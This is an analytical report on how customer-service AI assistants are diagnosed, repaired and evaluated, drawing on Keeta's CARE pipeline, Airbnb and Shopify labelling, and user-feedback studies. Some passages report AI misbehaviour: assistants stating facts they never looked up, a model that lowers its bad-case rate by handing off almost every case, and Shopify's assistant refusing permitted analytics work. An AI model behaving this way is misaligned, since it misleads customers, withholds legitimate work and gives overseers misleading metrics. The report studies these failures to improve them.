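Jiang and colleagues follow two conversations through this procedure. In both, V0 replied to a customer in Saudi Arabia on 1 August 2026, and its replies were judged by the same two rules. If the customer hasn't selected an order, the assistant must call a lookup tool, and if the tool finds no order, the assistant may only ask the customer to pick one. If the customer says the current order is the wrong one, the assistant must ask for the right one and must not reuse the earlier result.

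In the first conversation, a customer had cancelled an order from one restaurant, Merchant A, because the courier was late, and the refund had not arrived more than an hour later. The assistant never said where the money was. It asked the customer to confirm the order in a list, and the app suggested a delivered order from a different restaurant, Merchant B. The lookup tool had found no order each time, so the rules allowed the assistant only to ask. It had neither guessed an order nor invented a refund. The first review rejected the analysis. After a correction, the second review judged the conversation to be expected behaviour.

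In the second, a customer had paid for an order that the app never confirmed. The customer named Merchant A, but the assistant looked up a Merchant B order from three days earlier and reported that it had arrived and had no refund request. When the customer objected, the assistant acknowledged the mix-up in its message and asked for the right order, but the card it showed was still for Merchant B. The customer clicked to confirm the card. The assistant looked up the wrong order again, then passed the customer to a human agent without checking the Merchant A order. The reviewer confirmed this as a bad case and marked the report on the Merchant B order as the first error. A judge that read only the assistant's words would probably have missed the later error, which was in the card.

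Inspection took 26 minutes for the first case and 18.5 for the second. Human annotators worked at a similar pace in *AgentRx*, a Microsoft study by Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), spending an average of 20 minutes on each failed retail-service conversation. But models can work on many cases at once, so they reduce the staff needed rather than the time per case.

In the first conversation, the assistant followed its procedure, so its behavior counted as "expected", but the customer named one restaurant, got a card for another and learned nothing about the refund. Such a customer may well leave a one-star rating. The app suggested the wrong restaurant's order in both conversations, so the two may share a cause in the software. Closing the first as "no issue" gives nobody a reason to look for that cause, and it trains the detector to treat similar conversations as less suspicious.

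### Deciding what caused the failure

In the second conversation, the lookup tool kept returning the Merchant B order, so the tool may have caused the model's error. For this reason, every confirmed failure goes through *attribution*, which assigns a cause before any data from it is used for training. The *harness* in this table is the software that assembles the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and delivers its replies.

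| Cause | Evidence for it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | The case becomes training data |
| Procedure or prompt | The instructions are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Their owners revise them |
| Tool, harness or routing | A tool call or route doesn't match what the software expects | Engineers repair the software |
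| Judge or inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | The team recalibrates the judge and discards the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Operations staff restore the service, and the case gets no quality label |

Where possible, the system replays the case and changes the model, the instructions or the tool, one at a time. If the failure disappears only when the tool changes, the tool is the likely cause. A prompt change on the same day as the failure isn't enough to establish the cause, because the two may be unrelated. If replay can't separate the possible causes, the case keeps several of them or the label "unknown".

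Suppose the lookup tool was at fault in the Merchant B conversation but the team trained on the case anyway. The example would reward the model for ignoring the tool's answer. That might help while the tool was broken, but after engineers repaired it, the model would still ignore correct answers and ask customers to pick orders that the system had already found. The workaround would also hide the tool's failures, so the engineers might never learn that it was broken.

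Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution relies partly on a model's judgment and that they don't report its accuracy. Results from other systems suggest that the task is hard. Barke and colleagues collected 39 failed runs of an assistant serving simulated retail customers, and annotators marked the first error from which each run never recovered. GPT-5 picked that exact step in 29.9% of cases. When it was also given a log of broken rules, which an automatic system had compiled from the policy, the tool definitions and the conversation, the share rose to 42.7%. Newer models have done little better. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 29 retail runs from the same benchmark, without such a log. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 31% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 41%.

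Vague labels don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, since three of Barke and colleagues' annotators reached an average kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 30 runs. In a third of the retail failures, the underlying problem was missing information about what the customer wanted. GPT-5, the judge, labelled none of these correctly, even with the log and a checklist. If CARE's external model makes the same mistake, it will sometimes attribute a failure to the in-house model when nobody could have made a good decision with the information available.

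Raj and colleagues found a similar weakness when the fault lay outside the agent. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full records of 50 failed runs, most of them long technical tasks, and asked it to classify the cause. In one pass it found only 5% of the cases in which the benchmark was defective. A follow-up prompt telling it to challenge its answer and read evidence it had skipped raised the share to 50% without any false positives. On the much shorter retail runs, the same kind of prompting made both models slightly worse, probably because they had already read everything and the prompt only led them to change their answers. More review therefore helps mainly when the model has not yet read all the evidence.

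Training a judge may help more than using a bigger model. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six frontier judges on long software and computer-use runs. The best located the first mistake in only 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on mistakes that people had marked, did better than all six.

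None of these figures estimates CARE's own accuracy. CARE can replay a case or leave it undecided, so the diagnoses it accepts may be right much more often. Still, an operator copying the design would be wise to have people independently diagnose a sample of cases and compare their answers with CARE's. V5 learned from just 280 repaired decisions. If one diagnosis in five were wrong and the later checks missed these errors, 56 of those examples would correct something that was not the model's fault.

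### Repairing one decision

When attribution does blame the model, the full conversation is still unsuitable for training. After the first mistake, the customer and the assistant were both reacting to it, and a corrected model would never have reached those turns. The system therefore looks for the earliest unacceptable decision:

$$
t^* = \min\{\,t : a_t \notin A^*(h_t, c)\,\}
$$

Here a_t is the assistant's action at step t, h_t is all the information available to it then, c is the policy, prompts and tools in force, and A* is the set of acceptable actions. If the earliest fault is in a tool, the case goes to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, because the tool had already corrupted the situation the model was responding to.

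The training input is the exact request that the model received at step t*. It excludes the wrong reply, everything that followed it, and the diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues apply the same standard when they label mistakes, judging each step only on the information available to the agent at the time.

An external model (here GPT-5.6 Sol) then proposes the smallest change that would correct the decision. It may change only that decision and use only the tools that were available. The repair must follow the policy in force at the time, even if Keeta has since changed it. It also must not contain any fact the assistant couldn't have known. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the model has read a diagnosis written with knowledge of how the conversation ended.

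In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a status tool returned only "not picked up", but the assistant told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair can delete the claim about the restaurant but is not allowed to add the order's real status if that emerged only later. The more specific reply would look better to a reader who knows the outcome, but a model trained on such replies would learn to state specific facts without looking them up.

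The same conditions would limit any repair of the Merchant B conversation. If the error was attributed to the model, the conversation would be cut just before the assistant reported on the wrong order. By then the customer had named Merchant A and the tool had returned Merchant B, so in a suitable repair the assistant might ask the customer to pick the right order. It couldn't promise a refund or say what had happened to the Merchant A order, because it had never looked that order up. If the error was attributed to the tool, there would be nothing to train on. Jiang and colleagues don't say which of the two it was.

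Code then checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged and that any tool call has a valid format. A verifier judges, among other things, whether the fault was the model's, whether the repair removes it and whether the new decision follows the policy. Failing any check rejects the repair. Passing shows only that the decision is acceptable at that point, since nobody continues the conversation to see whether the customer gets the money.

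Before training, the team limits near-duplicates so that a few common patterns don't take up most of the update. The limit is typically two repairs for the same kind of repeated handoff request and five for similar stock phrases of comfort. The team then uses self-distillation, because SFT and DPO both broke the model on a set this small. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the repair.

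### The release score

A candidate version first handles a set of simulated cases. A language model plays the customer, and a separate simulator tracks the true state of the order. That state changes only when someone performs a valid action or simulated time passes, so falsely claiming that a refund was issued doesn't change the order. The model playing the customer receives only the information a real customer would have seen, so it can't reveal the answer to the assistant.

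Two cases can differ in a single hidden fact. For example, the customer may open both by reporting that the food hasn't arrived, but in one the order is still on its way and in the other it is recorded as delivered. To handle both correctly, the assistant has to look up the order and act on the result. It passes a case if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. The *simulation accuracy* is the share of cases it passes.

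The external model then inspects the same simulated conversations for bad cases, this time including problems of tone and language. The release score S is the mean of the two results, with the bad-case rate R subtracted from 100:

$$
S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{simulation accuracy} + (100 - R)\big]
$$

V5 passed 94.10% of the cases and had a bad-case rate of 1.97%, so its score is (94.10 + 98.03) / 2, or 96.07. A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It must then compare well with GPT-5.4 with real customers, and a person must approve it. For a general assistant, which has no orders to check, the inspection half of this score would be far easier to reproduce than the simulation half.

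The score has to include both the bad-case rate and the pass rate on simulated cases, because a model can keep its bad-case rate low by making few decisions. The model that DPO had reduced to immediate handoffs had a bad-case rate of only 1.88%, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases.

A simple mean also counts every failed case equally, whether the problem is a wrong refund or a cold tone. A candidate could therefore issue more wrong refunds and make up for them with better tone, which an operator might not want. Jiang and colleagues define a successful replacement as one that, among other things, commits no more serious rule violations than GPT-5.4 under each set of policies and tools, but the release score has no such limit. A team could add one by rejecting any candidate that issues more wrong refunds than the deployed version, whatever its mean.

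### Results from V0 to V5

All six versions and GPT-5.4 were tested on the same 559 simulated cases. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that are four or five stars out of five. The gap is CARE-31B's satisfaction minus GPT-5.4's in the same period.

| Version | In service (2026) | Simulation accuracy (%) | Bad-case rate (%) | Release score | Satisfaction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
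| V0 | 30 July to 11 August | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11 to 18 August | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18 to 27 August | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August to 4 September | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10 to 24 September | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 5 to 15 October | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Throughout | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |

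The release score rose with every version, but the bad-case rate improved mainly from V0 to V1 and from V4 to V5, and hardly changed in between. V4 had two fewer bad cases than V3 and one more failed simulation, a difference that another run of the same test could easily reverse. From V4 to V5, bad cases fell from 23 to 11, while failed simulations rose by six.

V5's result probably overstates its performance slightly, because the team trained four variants and deployed the one with the highest release score on these same 559 cases. But even the worst variant had only 16 bad cases, so selection can't explain most of the fall in bad cases. The rates for V0, V1 and V2 don't match any whole number of cases out of 559, so the number of cases counted may have varied slightly, though not by enough to change the overall trend.

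A lower bad-case rate may not mean better service, because the inspection procedure that chose the training failures also marks this test. Jiang and colleagues keep the training and test cases separate, but they recognise that the model may still have learned what this judge flags. Simulation accuracy is a partial check because it depends on what happened to the order, and V5 scored slightly lower on it than V2, V3 and V4. However, the team hasn't yet measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. They also haven't reported how the inspection's verdicts compare with human labels in the languages the assistant serves, so readers can't tell whether V5's bad-case rate of 1.97% reflects a true failure rate of 2% or 6%.

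V1 is the clearest example of the risk of relying on the offline score. It scored higher than V0 on both offline measures and had a bad-case rate about a third lower, but with real customers the gap behind GPT-5.4 widened from 4.57 points to 8.02.

The widening could be due to chance, since V1 served for only a week and few customers left ratings in the early periods. The offline tests may also reward something other than what customers rate, as in the first refund conversation, where the assistant followed the rules and left the customer with nothing. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The online condition for release is also rather vague, because Jiang and colleagues don't say how large a gap would stop a release. V1, V2 and V3 each trailed GPT-5.4 by more than three points, yet the team built the next version on each.

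V5's lead of 1.73 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.47). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse than GPT-5.4 to about 6 points better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have reached parity, which is reasonable if parity means no significant difference in the ratings, but V5 could still be a few points worse. It was 5.87 points ahead on complaints about food quality and 3.29 behind on refunds and compensation, though each of these figures is based on even fewer ratings. Keeta might accept a small loss of satisfaction in return for the cost saving.

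Changes to the harness make the trend harder to interpret. Engineers altered the harness between versions, for example to repair defects, and applied each change to both models at the same time. Jiang and colleagues argue that the gap between the models is therefore unaffected, but this holds only if each change helps both models equally. The online inspection examined CARE-31B's conversations, so the repairs it prompted may have helped CARE-31B more than GPT-5.4. Some of the progress since V0 may therefore come from changes to the harness rather than from training. Running V0 again in the October harness, beside V5, would show how much.

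The 559 cases also cover only one version of Keeta's policies. The training data mixes failures from several policy versions, each judged by the policy in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. The team hasn't yet tested whether this works, either by giving a candidate an older policy or by measuring how well a deployed version follows a rule that changed after its training.

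## Field comparisons of labels from support staff, contractors and models

Zhao and colleagues compared kinds of labeller at Airbnb. They moved labelling from a separate offline process into the live work of 40 support agents. Neither Meituan report makes such a comparison.

### Airbnb's pilot with 40 support agents

Under the old process, Airbnb's team labelled logs and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a tool called Labelbox, and reviewers then checked the labels. In the pilot, the agents answered customers in the United States by message and had hours rather than seconds to reply. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day. At that rate, 40 people can label 5,000 cases in less than three weeks, and the pilot collected slightly more than 5,000. The team also automated the retraining, so changing who did the labelling only partly explains why update time fell from three months to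 weeks.

For each case the system showed two candidate replies in random order, and the agent supplied four kinds of label:

- *Preference*: which reply is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better.
- *Adoption*: whether the agent would use the reply, with a written reason.
- *Knowledge relevance*: whether the articles given to the model had any bearing on the case.
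- *Missing knowledge*: any policy or practice the agent relied on that the system had not found.

Zhao and colleagues report an "agreement" score for how well an agent's label fits what the agent then wrote to the customer. A human expert and an LLM each check the fit, and the score averages their results. An agent contradicts the label by preferring reply A but sending reply B, or by marking the cancellation policy as irrelevant and then advising the customer to cancel under it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether two agents would give the same case the same label.

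The last two columns of this table come from a side experiment on about 2,000 cases, in which agents used the same tool either during the conversation or after it ended.

| Label | Old offline process (%) | Main pilot (%) | Side experiment, immediate (%) | Side experiment, delayed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 63.5 | 83.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| Adoption | 72.1 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Knowledge relevance | 43.6 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
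| Missing knowledge | Not measured | Not given | 76.5 | 63.9 |

Labelling live can't explain the very large improvement in relevance labels, because agents who labelled afterwards did just as well. The more likely causes are the new tool, which puts the articles beside the conversation, and the labeller having personally handled the case. The improvement in preference labels is less certain. In the side experiment, immediate preference labels scored 67.5%, much closer to the old process than to the main pilot's 83.2%, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

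Only the missing-knowledge labels improved when they were collected immediately. An agent who has just quoted a refund amount knows which internal note it came from, but may not remember an hour later. The gain was smaller when a human expert checked the labels (from 70.3% to 76.8%) than when an LLM did (from 57.6% to 76.1%). Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting missing knowledge immediately where customers can wait briefly, and everything else after the reply has been sent. That would also make the method usable in live chat.

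They justify averaging the two checkers' scores by citing a correlation above 0.90 between them. The eight pairs of averages they publish, for four labels at two times, are enough to produce a correlation of 0.90. That correlation shows that both checkers find relevance labels more consistent than preference labels, but not that both checkers object to the same individual labels, which matters more if the LLM will decide which labels to discard.

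The median times for the four labelling steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for each agent. Zhao and colleagues say these agents stayed about as productive as those who did no labelling, but they give no figures and warn that fatigue could set in over a longer period.

### What the agents' labels did to the models

The team trained one set of models on the offline labels and another on the agents' labels, and later repeated the training on the agents' labels without the LLM filter that removes doubtful examples. Recall is the share of relevant articles that the search ranks in its top 75, and precision is the share of the top eight that are relevant. The citation score is the number of articles cited by both the model and the agent, divided by the number cited by either. If the model cites two articles and the agent cites three, with one in common, the score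 is 1/4.

| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Agents' labels | Agents' labels, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.670 |
| Search precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.394 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| Citation | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.880 |

Compared with the starting point, the agents' labels raised recall by 11.7%, precision by 14.8%, helpfulness by 8.4% and citation by 38.1%, though citation remains poor because it started so low. In a direct comparison, people preferred the new model's replies in 60% of cases and the old model's in 33%. But the offline labels alone produced between 41% and 70% of each gain in the table. The test also favours the agents' labels somewhat, because its cases are the most recent tenth of those labels. A model trained on labels from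 another tool and period was therefore tested against a kind of label it had not been trained on.

The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Without the filter, the scores for recall, precision and citation are identical to the offline results to the third decimal place, which could be a coincidence or a reused set of figures. If the figures are right, the agents' labels were no better than the old ones on these three measures until an LLM filtered them. The filter barely changed helpfulness or correctness. When the team repeated the filtered training, helpfulness was 0.703 instead of 0.713, so a difference of 0.007 is well within the variation between runs.

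Filtering out disputed labels doesn't always help. The ranking model did best on labels that annotators and reviewers agreed about, but the search model did best when the team also included disputed ones.

The third side experiment concerns preferences. Training only on replies that agents had called "better" or "significantly better" raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also required that the agent had adopted the reply, citation rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell back to 0.718. Adoption thus cost two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. I would not be surprised if much of that loss was harmless,

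 since the helpfulness score comes partly from a model trained on people's preferences, and training on preferences raises such a score almost automatically. An agent comparing two replies can pick the more fluent one without opening the article behind it. Sending a reply to a customer probably makes the same agent check.

The benefit also depends on the model. The agents' labels raised the helpfulness of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.373 to 0.636, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved only from 0.632 to 0.644. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so an operator with a current model is likely to benefit more from the labels about articles and missing policies than from the preferences. The pilot was also short and covered only English.

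### Shopify's contradictory refusal labels

Airbnb's agents knew the business they were labelling, whereas Shopify tried outside annotators for a part of Sidekick that turns a merchant's request into a database query selecting customers. The training data consisted of tens of thousands of real queries that had passed evaluation and included no refusals. As a result, when a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model wrote a query even though Shopify doesn't store occupations. The query returned nobody, and the merchant could conclude that none of the shop's customers were doctors.

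Toloka, a company that supplies annotators, helped produce about 600 ordinary examples and 602 refusals. When Shopify's team merged these with the production data, they found that similar, and sometimes identical, requests had opposite labels. The team then gave four frontier models examples from the Toloka set and had them relabel the whole training corpus. The team changed a label only if all four models agreed on the verdict and gave consistent reasons. Otherwise, they dropped the example.

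The skill's evaluation score was 0.619 for the production model, 0.762 after simple merging and 0.798 after curation by the panel. If the scores from Shopify's two tests are comparable, about four-fifths of the improvement came from having any refusal examples, even contradictory ones. The final model refused correctly in 86.3% of cases, with a false positive rate of 4.6%.

Calibrating four judges on Toloka's labels was the right decision for requests like the one for doctors, even though those labels had just contradicted the production record. The contradiction doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because the two sources measured different things. Production recorded a "success" when a query passed evaluation, and a query for doctors can run without error even if the data can't satisfy the request. Toloka's annotators judged whether the data could satisfy the request at all, which matters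 more in such cases.

Some of the contradictions were probably mistakes, though. An outside annotator who doesn't know every field in Shopify's database may mark a request as impossible when an engineer could write the query. The panel can't separate these mistakes from the sound refusals, because it learned what "impossible" means from both. Shopify reports a kappa above 0.75 between each judge and the Toloka labels, which measures how closely the judges match those labels, errors included. Shopify doesn't say whether the judges had already seen the labels used to score them.

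Requiring unanimity helps only with errors that the judges make independently. If each judge were wrong on a random 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, all four would be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases. If all four learned from the examples that a certain kind of request is impossible, they would agree on the error nearly every time and spread it across the corpus. Shopify acknowledges that the judges inherit the seed's errors. A simple precaution would be to have product experts settle 50 of the contradictions before any calibration. If they sided with production in 10, the labels would need correcting first.

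Toloka later named unnecessary refusals as one of two main causes of poor quality in segmentation and analytics. In one case, the assistant broke down transactions by location and payment type, then refused to continue unless the merchant picked one of the two. No published source traces this to the 602 refusals, but overly strict refusal labels would produce this kind of failure.

Shopify's more recent process starts with its own experts. In a post on Sidekick's continual learning loop, Shopify advises having two product experts independently label 25 random conversations, and rewriting the scoring guide if their kappa is around 0.2. Twenty-five conversations are enough to reveal a very poor scoring guide but too few to set a target for a judge, since a measured kappa of 0.6 could easily reflect a true value of 0.3 or 0.9. A panel of models then tries to repair failed conversations, and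 Toloka's annotators correct those it can't. Toloka, which sells this service, says Shopify staff review a sample of the annotators' labels every week and reduce the sample size as agreement stays high. This addresses the weakness of the earlier process, because people who know the product now check the reference labels.

### Contractors who let a model do the labelling

An operator that pays for human labels may receive some that were made by AI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate the replies, for example on whether the chatbot flatters the user or presents itself as human. Eight days later, on 22 September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that employers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects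 for having AI do their work.

One of them shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit the use of LLMs and that it removes anyone it catches. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, and one source said "tons" had been caught. This testimony is anonymous and includes no count, so it shows that some contractors use LLMs but not how common this is.

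Copied labels are especially harmful when a team uses them to check a model judge. Suppose a judge agrees with real human verdicts 80% of the time and with another model's verdicts 95% of the time. If a fifth of the "human" labels come from that other model, measured agreement rises to 83%, even though the judge still agrees with real human verdicts only 80% of the time.

Most estimates of how common AI-assisted submissions are come from research studies rather than commercial labelling. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports earlier published estimates of 0% to 35%.

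Earlier estimates of AI use in crowd work range from 0% to 35%, and all of them rest on self-reports or on detection tools that often disagree. One study instead matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with their submissions on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, and the researchers who commissioned the work routinely approved them. The method can't detect the use of other chatbots, and people willing to donate their histories may have less to hide. Still, direct observation is better evidence than the older estimates. If a few people account for most of the AI-assisted work, capping the number of labels each person supplies would limit much of the damage.

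Smaller studies rely on traces of chatbot use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used software to record when participants copied survey text and pasted in outside text. This flagged 8% of Prolific participants in the basic version of the survey, probably about four people, since the study's 150 participants were spread over three versions. One had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" from a button in the chatbot's interface. The method would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

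Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed LLM use, but this figure doesn't show how many answers were affected. To spot it, they mostly relied on an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five used automatic detectors. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

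OpenAI's contractors get similar guidance. Internal rules that Cox obtained direct reviewers to look at the overall pattern, including repeated words, punctuation and speed, and forbid AI detectors as unreliable. This can work for written critiques, but not when someone only chooses between two replies, because the choice leaves no writing style to inspect.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for labels that crowd workers may have taken from an LLM. The operator has an LLM label the same items and groups the items by the LLM's answer. Within each group, the test measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same item, and subtracts how often their answers match on two different items. The difference measures the information that the worker shares with colleagues beyond what the LLM's answer already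 contained.

In this example, the LLM labels 100 replies as good. Two careful workers each mark 20 of them as bad, with 15 in common. The table compares one of these workers with four possible colleagues.

| Colleague | Match on the same reply | Match on different replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Copies the LLM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
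| Reverses an honest verdict | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.22 |

The copier scores zero here despite agreeing with the careful worker 80% of the time, a rate that would look respectable in an ordinary agreement report. The last two rows also matter because another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst reply, which a ban on AI would not prevent.

Zhang and colleagues tried the test on only two datasets, with simulated cheaters. It works best when the operator's LLM resembles the one the workers use, and someone who reads an item before deciding whether to copy can still evade it. It also needs several people to label each item. Airbnb's arrangement doesn't provide this, and instead uses the reply the agent sends to the customer as the check.

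### Which labels to ask of whom

The field evidence supports a rough division of the work:

| Label | Best source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reply fit to send? | Support agents | They have to deal with the customer afterwards |
| What information was missing? | Support agents, during the case | They know what they looked up, but soon forget |
| Can the product do this at all? | Product experts | Outsiders may not know its limits |
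| What should a failed reply have been? | Trained contractors, with expert checks | Agents and experts lack the time |
| Is the tone flattering or cold? | Several contractors per reply | No company record settles the question |
| Does a long written rule apply? | Models | They reread the whole rule every time |
| Does a label contradict the reply sent? | Models, with human samples | The task is narrow and the volume large |

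The entry on long rules is based on a comparison at Cisco. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and models the same detailed definitions of harmful content, one of them more than 300 lines long. On non-violent crime, the broadest category, three people were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models. On harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%, a difference of about two conversations in a test set of 392.

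Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that the annotators tended to file a conversation under a related category instead of checking whether each definition applied, and to react to alarming words without applying the rule's exceptions. Models can all agree and still be wrong, so their agreement alone doesn't justify replacing people. Statistical tests exist for making that decision. But when a refund policy changes every month, a model can apply the new text the same day, while annotators need retraining.

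Customer ratings are a separate source, and they measure whether the customer was pleased more than whether the assistant followed the policy.

### Unclear rules and careless annotators

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why annotators label the same conversation differently. They may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, which calls for training and quality control. The rule may be ambiguous, which calls for a clearer rule. Or they may hold different values, in which case somebody has to decide whose view counts. Taking a majority vote hides which of these caused the disagreement.

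A team at Apple and Harvard studied 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety ratings from 123 people. They fitted a few if-then rules to each person's ratings and compared them with rules fitted to experts' ratings. Some annotators mistakenly rated the user instead of the chatbot, marking a conversation as unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the chatbot replied well. Others consistently marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts called those replies safe, but the instructions didn't specify how to rate them, so the annotators' view was reasonable. The method identifies which features are associated with a person's ratings, but it doesn't explain why the person cares about them.

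Customer service has the same kind of gap. A quality-inspection rule might require the assistant to resolve refund requests but not specify whether a handoff counts as a resolution. Two careful annotators could then disagree on every handoff, even if they agree on all other cases.

Models are less likely to match a person's label on texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had labelled, and compared 13 models with one person at a time. The models matched that person about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because that person's label is also harder to predict on disputed texts. The drop still means that a model's "errors" on those texts are weak evidence against the model, and that replacing the annotators won't clarify an unclear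 rule.

Berlin and Swanda run models from different vendors on the same conversations, because these models are less likely to share a misreading. They trace each disagreement to a passage in the definition and draft a correction for a person to approve. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57 when full definitions replaced single paragraphs.

A trial round catches many gaps in the guidelines before they affect the labels. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 samples, and the researchers revised the guidelines before the real labelling began. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists fatigue and the order of items among the causes. Fatigue can make a careful annotator's labels look much like a careless one's. The survey also notes that finer rating scales produce more disagreement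 than yes-or-no labels.

The distribution of disputes is usually the best clue to whether the problem lies with an annotator or a rule. Suppose ten annotators label 200 conversations, with several people on each, and 30 end in dispute. If one annotator disagrees with the others in 20 of them, on unrelated subjects, the team should look at that person's work. If the disputes involve all ten annotators but 22 of them concern handoffs, the handoff rule needs another sentence. If one annotator dissents only on handoffs, the pattern is harder to interpret, and it is worth asking for their reason before correcting the labels, because they may have read the rule more closely than the others.

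## Studies of user feedback and conversation logs as sources of bad cases

Users also judge the assistant's replies, and the operator doesn't have to pay them. Some judgments are *explicit signals*, such as a thumbs-down, a heart or a written comment. Others are *implicit signals*, which the operator has to infer from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, leaving halfway through or asking for a human.

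Neither kind directly measures whether a reply was correct. The customer with the cracked blender would probably have given a thumbs-up to the false reply "I've issued your refund of $40". Two days later, she might have given a thumbs-down to the first truthful one.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | A reply that someone disliked enough to click | People who overlook the button or don't know the answer is wrong |
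| Thumbs-up or heart | A reply that pleased someone, perhaps by its tone | People who got what they needed and left |
| Comment | Sometimes the reason for a rating | Anyone in a hurry |
| Rephrased question | What the user meant the first time | People who accept the first answer or give up |
| Abandonment | Where conversations stop | Nobody, but satisfied users leave too |
| Request for a human | A problem the user thinks the assistant can't solve | People who don't know they can ask |

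Most failures may produce no complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The model identified failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. That share falls to about half among conversations with more than one user message.

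These figures are rough. Two models agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same list of tagged warning signs, but only moderately (0.62) when they read the conversations themselves, and neither kappa measures agreement with the users. Abandonment is especially ambiguous because a user who got a good answer and one who gave up can leave identical logs. This is a good reason for CARE's rule that low satisfaction alone never proves a failure.

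### What 495 thumbs-down revealed at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's internal assistant answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, company policy and the cafeteria menu. A router model sends each question to one of seven specialised components, and another model rewrites the question for the document search. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that employees gave 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up in the three months after release. The assistant received about 2,000 queries a week, so employees rated roughly one in twenty.

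The team traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down ratings (5.25%) to the router. It read 250 of the ratings and estimated that query rewriting accounted for about 3.2%, although it reports finding ten query-rewriting errors in that sample, which would be 4%. It put the remaining 91.5% in a category called "other".

In one routing error, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router chose the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In a rewriting error, the system expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", but RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services. Both employees learned only that the assistant couldn't answer. A thumbs-down doesn't distinguish the two errors, and a comment might not help much either, because employees can't see which component received their question.

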